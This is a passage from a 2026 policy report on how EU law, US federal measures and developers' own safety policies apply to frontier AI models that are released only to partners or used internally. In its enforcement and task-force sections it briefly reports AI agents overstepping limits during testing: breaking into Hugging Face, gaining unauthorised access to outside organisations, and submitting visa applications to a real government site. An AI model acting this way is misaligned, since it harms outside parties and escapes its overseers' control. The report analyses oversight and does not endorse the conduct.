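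| Send the AI Office a Model Report | Code | Due by placement |

The early duties are awkward to enforce. Suppose a developer trains a model in January and hasn't decided whether to sell it in the EU. If it starts selling the model there in June, it should have been assessing systemic risks since January. If it never sells it there, it may have had no duties at all. A regulator who asks about the model in March can't know which will happen, and the developer may not know either. Complying from the start is the careful choice, but a company that expects to keep a model internal has less reason to do so.

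The Code's rule on acceptable risk is stricter than anything in SB 53. A signatory may go on developing, supplying or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, though it sets its own criteria for that judgement in its framework.

#### Developers that have not signed the Code

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. It doesn't have to submit a Model Report in the Code's form, so the AI Office might have to ask separately about partner versions or internal use.

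Slaughter and May describes signing the Code as a difficult choice. In many areas the Code appears to require more than the act does, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the act. The Commission promises signatories "increased trust" but doesn't explain what that means. A developer with a partner-only model that doesn't sign would probably have fewer fixed steps to follow, but would be less certain whether it had done enough.

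### What happened with Mythos Preview

European authorities knew much less about Mythos Preview in April than their British counterparts, who had already tested it. The Decoder reports that POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it had opened talks with Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wouldn't say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the Code, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether those talks covered Mythos or whether the office had access to it.

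The EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, according to The Next Web. On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

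Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU got access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. ENISA was therefore testing the successor to the model that had caused the original concern. Regnier was also speaking about ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act, and didn't mention access for the AI Office.

The Commission also didn't announce whether the act applied to Mythos Preview. In April, Regnier told POLITICO that the Commission was examining the possible implications under EU law, and that the act requires providers like Anthropic to address their models' cyber risks. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market, and that a market release would have brought binding obligations.

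Caroli's conclusion is right only if no partner was using the model in the EU. The named launch partners were all American, but several have large European operations, and one European site with access could have been enough to make the conclusion wrong. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations. By June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, it would have been surprising if no partner was using the model in the EU.

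Whether Anthropic had binding duties thus depended on where its partners' staff were working, which outsiders could not easily check. Anthropic's own use of the model was even harder to classify, because some of that use might be essential to the products it sells in Europe.

The EU AI Act's rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine a provider for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Whether the rules covered unreleased models therefore had limited practical effect before then.

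### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations. If a model is too dangerous, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict it in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These last measures help most with models that customers already have, because removing a model from the EU market does not affect one that has never left its developer.

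The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A developer that releases a model only to partners therefore takes a serious risk if it ignores the AI Office's questions, even if it believes the act doesn't cover that model.

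Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. In April the AI Office had more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, but it had recently struggled to hire, according to The Decoder. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by April and had tested at least 16 models. Developers had given it earlier access, even though it has no comparable power to fine them.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems but kept the August date for enforcing the model rules. It doesn't appear to have changed when a model counts as placed on the market. The European Commission had proposed that the package give the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models. That would help when partners receive a restricted model inside another product, because one authority could examine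 both the model and the product.

#### The first cases

The AI Office is now examining how far the act applies to incidents that occurred during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Formal proceedings could begin as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

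Some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But according to Faisal (2026), Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Faisal's article, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, is on a small news site that mostly relays Bloomberg's reporting.

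This makes sense as policy, because the reasons for not regulating research are much weaker once it damages someone else's systems. The Act's text gives it less support. It exempts an activity based on when it takes place, and the only exception is for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet, though neither developer intended it to. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model.

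For some of these incidents, the Commission may not need the broader argument. One of the OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale on 9 July. If it was already on the EU market when the attack happened, the exemption for work done before a model is placed on the market shouldn't apply to it.

Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, Mythos 5, which partners use, and an internal test model that Anthropic has not released. The Commission has an obvious argument that the AI Act covers Opus 4.7 and, because of Fable 5, a good argument that it covers Mythos 5. To penalise Anthropic over the internal model, the Commission would probably have to show that the act can cover a model no customer has ever used.

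## What does the US federal government require?

Federal law sets no specific safety duties for a developer that releases a frontier model to partners. Congress has passed no statute on such releases, and most of what the government asked of developers in 2026 was formally voluntary. The main exception was a set of binding export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic from 12 to 30 June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models.

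### The executive order of 2 June

At first, the government's access to unreleased models depended on voluntary agreements. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had made such agreements with several leading developers.

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* four weeks later. This executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, not to companies. It gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

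- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to partners, so the framework applies even if the public never gets the model. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Some partners were using Claude Mythos Preview several weeks before its announcement on 7 April. If the framework had existed then, a full 30-day review would have had to start around when Anthropic's own staff began using the model.

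The order sets no conditions on internal use. A developer could use a covered model in its own research for a year before the framework's provisions for government access applied.

An earlier draft included a 90-day review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that officials reject as a partner can't sue under it.

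### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers that might be involved in weapons work. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, so the company needed a licence before a Canadian engineer could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether the engineer worked for a partner in Toronto or for Anthropic in San Francisco.

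Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so American defenders also lost access to the models.

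#### Was the order lawful?

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown describes several ways in which the letter went beyond earlier practice:

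- The model as technology: the act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any items for which the models were needed. Earlier federal rules on AI had covered model weights, not models themselves.
- Use as an export: partners use the models without receiving the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
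- The worldwide scope: the rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter covered all foreigners everywhere.

Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the order, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that each output could count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a regulated item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter names the models, not their outputs, and doesn't identify any such item. The essay adds that Commerce has said potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it. These objections to the letter as written seem strong, though Commerce could write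 a narrower letter.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it within weeks, apparently before any court had ruled on these questions, so the department could try the same approach again. It also acted without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

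#### How access came back

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let partners on the government's list and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Their access now depended on whether their employer was Anthropic or a listed partner, rather than on their nationality. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until Commerce ended the whole directive, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates to 30 June.

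The two-week bar on Anthropic's foreign staff is the clearest case so far of the federal government restricting internal use at a frontier developer, but it applied to staff because they were foreign, regardless of what they were doing with the models.

### The GPT-5.6 preview and later partner lists

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,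 and wanted all relevant parts of government to have tested and approved it.

OpenAI said that, in the approval process, it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The government had approved all the first users, and OpenAI expected the list to grow the following week. OpenAI did not name these customers, and officials published no criteria for choosing them. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had rejected anyone, or why.

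CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI seems to have published what these tests covered. The tests probably concerned the model's hacking ability and its safeguards, since those were the reasons given for the request. The limits ended with the public launch on 9 July.

Government approval of partners continued after the preview. On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were now using a federal programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. It is unclear whether officials also review the security teams that have applied for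 Anthropic's three access tiers since October.

### The framework is finished but not public

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

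Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that one source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials didn't let attendees photograph the text, so companies have been relying partly on memory.

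Officials encouraged companies to submit versions of their models as close to public release as possible. This makes testing more informative, because the government sees roughly what customers will get. But the advice is hard to reconcile with the order, which puts the review before partners get access, and it doesn't cover models with no planned public release. Anthropic expected from the start that Mythos Preview would not go on general sale, so there was no planned public launch to time a submission around.

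The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these were less capable than the best closed American models. That is a reason to spend less time reviewing them, but a developer can't withdraw an open model if it later proves dangerous. If open models catch up, the framework will provide for a review of models released to 20 vetted companies but not of equally capable open ones.

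### What the Super Intelligence Force does

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

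One of the task force's jobs is to carry out an accord that AI chief executives signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the accord involves six frontier developers and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only if the industry collaborates with the government and others.

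The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, members didn't discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

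The task force has nevertheless demanded that developers report incidents involving their models immediately. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Federal agencies separately published voluntary incident practices for developers, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

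*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the task force had also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, but its statute carries penalties. Compliance with the federal deadline seems to depend on the accord and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

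### Did approval come with safety duties?

Government approval put few known safety duties on developers and none on partners. The table shows what each measure is known to have required.

| Measure in 2026 | Legal force | Effect on who gets access | Known safety duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from May | Voluntary | None | Share models for testing |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 12–30 June | Binding | Barred foreign nationals, then exempted listed organisations | None published |
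| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June–9 July | Request | Government approved each customer | None published, though CAISI did more testing |
| Review framework, from August | Voluntary | Government helps choose early partners | Possibly secure storage and access logs during the review |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October | No clear legal basis for its demands | None known | Report incidents immediately and hire outside auditors |

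Axios reports that under the framework, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, with the model in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who used it. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. The executive order calls for protection against leaks and insiders when the government has a developer's model, so the limits may apply only to officials. If they also apply to the developer's staff, they would restrict internal use, but only briefly and only for developers who volunteer.

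OpenAI did the monitoring during the GPT-5.6 preview. Its classifiers checked outputs, and its staff used the period to learn whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Nothing public shows that the government set a standard for these safeguards, or told partners to keep logs, restrict which employees used the model or report problems. Officials may have agreed to such terms privately, but if so, other companies can't follow them and outsiders can't check whether anyone complied.

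The government influenced safeguards indirectly. Before Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method that had worried officials. In practice, this may have been a condition of lifting the controls. But the government published no rule on how well a classifier must work, so the next developer in this position would have to negotiate that standard itself.

Partners still have duties under ordinary federal law. A partner's employee who uses a model to break into someone else's computer commits a crime, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise such cases. The threat of prosecution deters deliberate misuse but gives well-meaning partners no guidance on how to supervise an agent.

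### Is this informal licensing?

Critics say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or clear limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got a model, with no law or oversight.

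Officials could favour some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no appeal. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The GPT-5.6 request two weeks later makes this less likely, since it shows that officials were also worried about other developers' models. But OpenAI got a request and a preview, whereas Anthropic got an order that took its models offline. There may have been good reasons, such as OpenAI's earlier cooperation or the reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted on them.

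Smaller developers have a related complaint. Critics warn that Washington may be quietly choosing who gets a head start, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Companies that haven't seen the framework may also avoid a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

As the White House says, its order rules out mandatory licensing. But Anthropic needed a licence under the export controls, and OpenAI was under pressure to agree to the preview. The White House's statement that companies alone decide when to release a model is therefore correct only about the order.

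Security concerns also give the government a reasonable case for stepping in. Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and officials feared what hostile governments or criminals would do with similarly capable models. A public launch is hard to reverse once attackers have used the model, while a two-week delay does relatively little harm. Normal rulemaking would also have taken far longer than developers needed to release another model. Some secrecy is justified too. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers assess and improve their own systems.

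This case is stronger for GPT-5.6 than for Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. The case also does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Publishing who may become a partner, how long a decision takes and how to contest it would not help hackers.

OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 limits as the fastest way to a wide release but argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". It said the process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a quick launch, but its point about defenders is fair, because 20 approved companies can protect only a small part of the world's software.

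Anthropic has objected more to the process than to government control itself. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in another organisation's press release (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

"Informal licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July, when officials decided which organisations could use two companies' newest models. The term fits the framework less well, because a developer can still legally decline to take part. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to show and could challenge a refusal. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current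 approach.

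## What have developers promised in their own safety policies?

The federal government has published no safety standard for partner-only models, and state laws mostly require large developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. The most specific rules are therefore in the developers' own frontier safety policies. These policies cover internal use more clearly than partner-only release. They usually treat limiting a model to vetted users as a safeguard and rarely attach new duties to it.

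The policies also leave the developer to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR gave reasons to doubt one such judgement by Anthropic, but the public can't see most of the evidence METR found most useful.

### How the policies compare

The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the 2025 versions of the other two.

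| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| What starts an assessment | A fixed schedule, plus public release or internal use of a much riskier model | Planned outside release of a frontier model, or a big advance in agents used only internally | Regular tests for early signs of dangerous capabilities |
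| What must then be in place | A published case that the benefits justify the risks, and specific protections against biological and chemical weapons | At the High level, safeguards before release; at the Critical level, safeguards during development too | A safety case before outside launch and, for the most advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
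| What the company publishes | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards | System cards | Model cards and safety reports |

A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

These policies rarely require a developer to do anything when it finishes a training run. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest, because it requires safeguards during development. This requirement led OpenAI to pause some internal work on Astra in 2026 until it had stronger security controls.

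OpenAI's framework also lists vetting users as a way to prevent misuse, so the company can meet its own requirement by releasing a risky model only to trusted partners. But vetting does little to prevent harm that an agent causes without being told to.

The other three companies' 2025 policies predate the large partner-only releases. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had the strictest response on paper. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a small research team. In the worst cases, it would stop development. This left no obvious room for giving such a model to partners. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* required a deeper assessment when early tests showed a dangerous capability, and left the final deployment decision to executives. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relied heavily on benchmark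 scores and suggested that only trusted parties, partners and government agencies might get a future model's full functionality.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

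The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the new version removed the clearest point at which the policy could have forced Anthropic to stop.

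The policy now has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known methods and the other for new ones. Another concerns misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, and the last, models that automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

#### When Risk Reports are due

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe its models' risks as of a date no more than 30 days before publication and explain whether the models' benefits justify those risks. Anthropic published the second report in mid-August 2026, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

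A report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. An internal model qualifies automatically if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company made the determination on 1 May, the analysis would be due on 31 May, three months after staff began using the model.

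The rule has led to some disclosure. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, the internal model the company had no plans to release. The policy probably required this, because the February report had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Where partner-only models fit

The policy refers to "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models without defining either term, and a model that only partners can use doesn't clearly fit either one. The classification matters most for biological risks. If a partner-only model counts as public, a Risk Report must cover it. If it counts as internal, a dangerous ability to help with biological weapons wouldn't alone require a report to cover the model, because the criteria for internal models include only misalignment and automated research.

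This problem mainly affects fully withheld models. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5, so Anthropic would have to cover that model anyway. Mythos Preview had no public version, but Anthropic still published a system card and an *Alignment Risk Update* for it.

An earlier version of the policy, in effect from October 2024, was clearer about partners. It required intensive attempts to break a model's safeguards before general access, but required access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and "sufficiently trusted users". In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it planned to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use.

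The current policy keeps small parts of this approach. Its protections against biological weapons include access controls for trusted users, whom the company can exempt from its filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the policy doesn't specify what those contracts must contain.

#### Who approves the reports, and when outsiders must review them

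Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect board members. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

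Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions are so significant that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time.

The terms of a mandatory review are fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, have 30 days to comment, and may publicly criticise the report and its redactions. But whether a review is mandatory depends on Anthropic's own judgement about the threshold, which the review would check.

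### Why the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but none of the four thresholds in its safety policy concerns cyberattacks. Version 3.1 was in force on 7 April, and the changes Anthropic has recorded since then don't include removing a cyber threshold. The company had also judged the model's catastrophic risk to be low in the areas the policy covers.

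The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the policy's core threat models. One argument for leaving them out is that a typical cyberattack falls well short of the existential threats and global destabilisation the policy addresses. But Anthropic itself thought the danger serious enough to withhold its best model from general release.

Even a cyber threshold might not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold mostly means that the company must analyse the risk, publish its reasoning and carry out its planned protections. Anthropic therefore withheld the model voluntarily, and it was equally free to sell Fable 5 to the public two months later.

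Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access, which restrained internal use more directly than a Risk Report does. Such a review comes before the risk begins, whereas a Risk Report may come months later and cover decisions the company has already made.

The review lasted only a day and didn't catch everything, since Anthropic later changed the model's training after seeing problems in early internal use. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require such a review or set a minimum length for one, but the August Risk Report describes a review process before internal deployment, which suggests that the practice has continued.

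### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, on varying terms. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section of the August report using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments. A veto is still a poor arrangement for an independent check, because the public would probably never hear about a review that a company had blocked. METR expected different terms in future.

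METR had much better access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. It also learned when particular models became available to most employees, which may be the closest thing to a launch date for a model that never reaches customers. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

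#### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate progress. The second condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

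Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold improvement each year. The doubled rate would then be a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

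According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

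METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low in July. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism seems fair, because a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, yet the public wording put Anthropic below the threshold at which its policy required outside review.

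By October, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

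These figures don't exactly match the policy's test. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR's baseline runs to late 2025, when AI was already helping. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before the increase, which would make the increase look larger. Still, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

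#### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their research.

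There is a safety reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one, since a published guide to faster AI development could make the race between developers more dangerous. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help others speed up AI development. METR's access was still a large improvement on having only the company's public report, which contained no sign of the private doubts about the factor of two.

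#### What changed when Anthropic met the threshold

In November, an Anthropic securities filing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second filing, on 10 November, said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that model probably had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the second filing and the system card can both be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

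The distinction could affect outside review, which the detailed rule requires when a Risk Report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic meets the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that its next report doesn't require outside review. That would be strange, because the policy lists outside review among the company's plans for this threshold.

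Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July change, AI that greatly speeds up research doesn't meet the threshold if overall progress stays steady for other reasons. Revising a threshold while approaching it invites suspicion, but Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the threshold.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans, among other measures at this level, to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. The August report describes an employee whose agents nobody was logging, which suggests that the company's logs were not yet comprehensive.

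Anthropic has also gone beyond its written policy. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

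Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this pause. It commits the company to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong protections, and neither seems to have been true. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself prevent partner-only release or internal use. If new models go only to partners and staff during the pause, the unclear parts of the policy will matter more.

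### What Google and OpenAI report about their internal models

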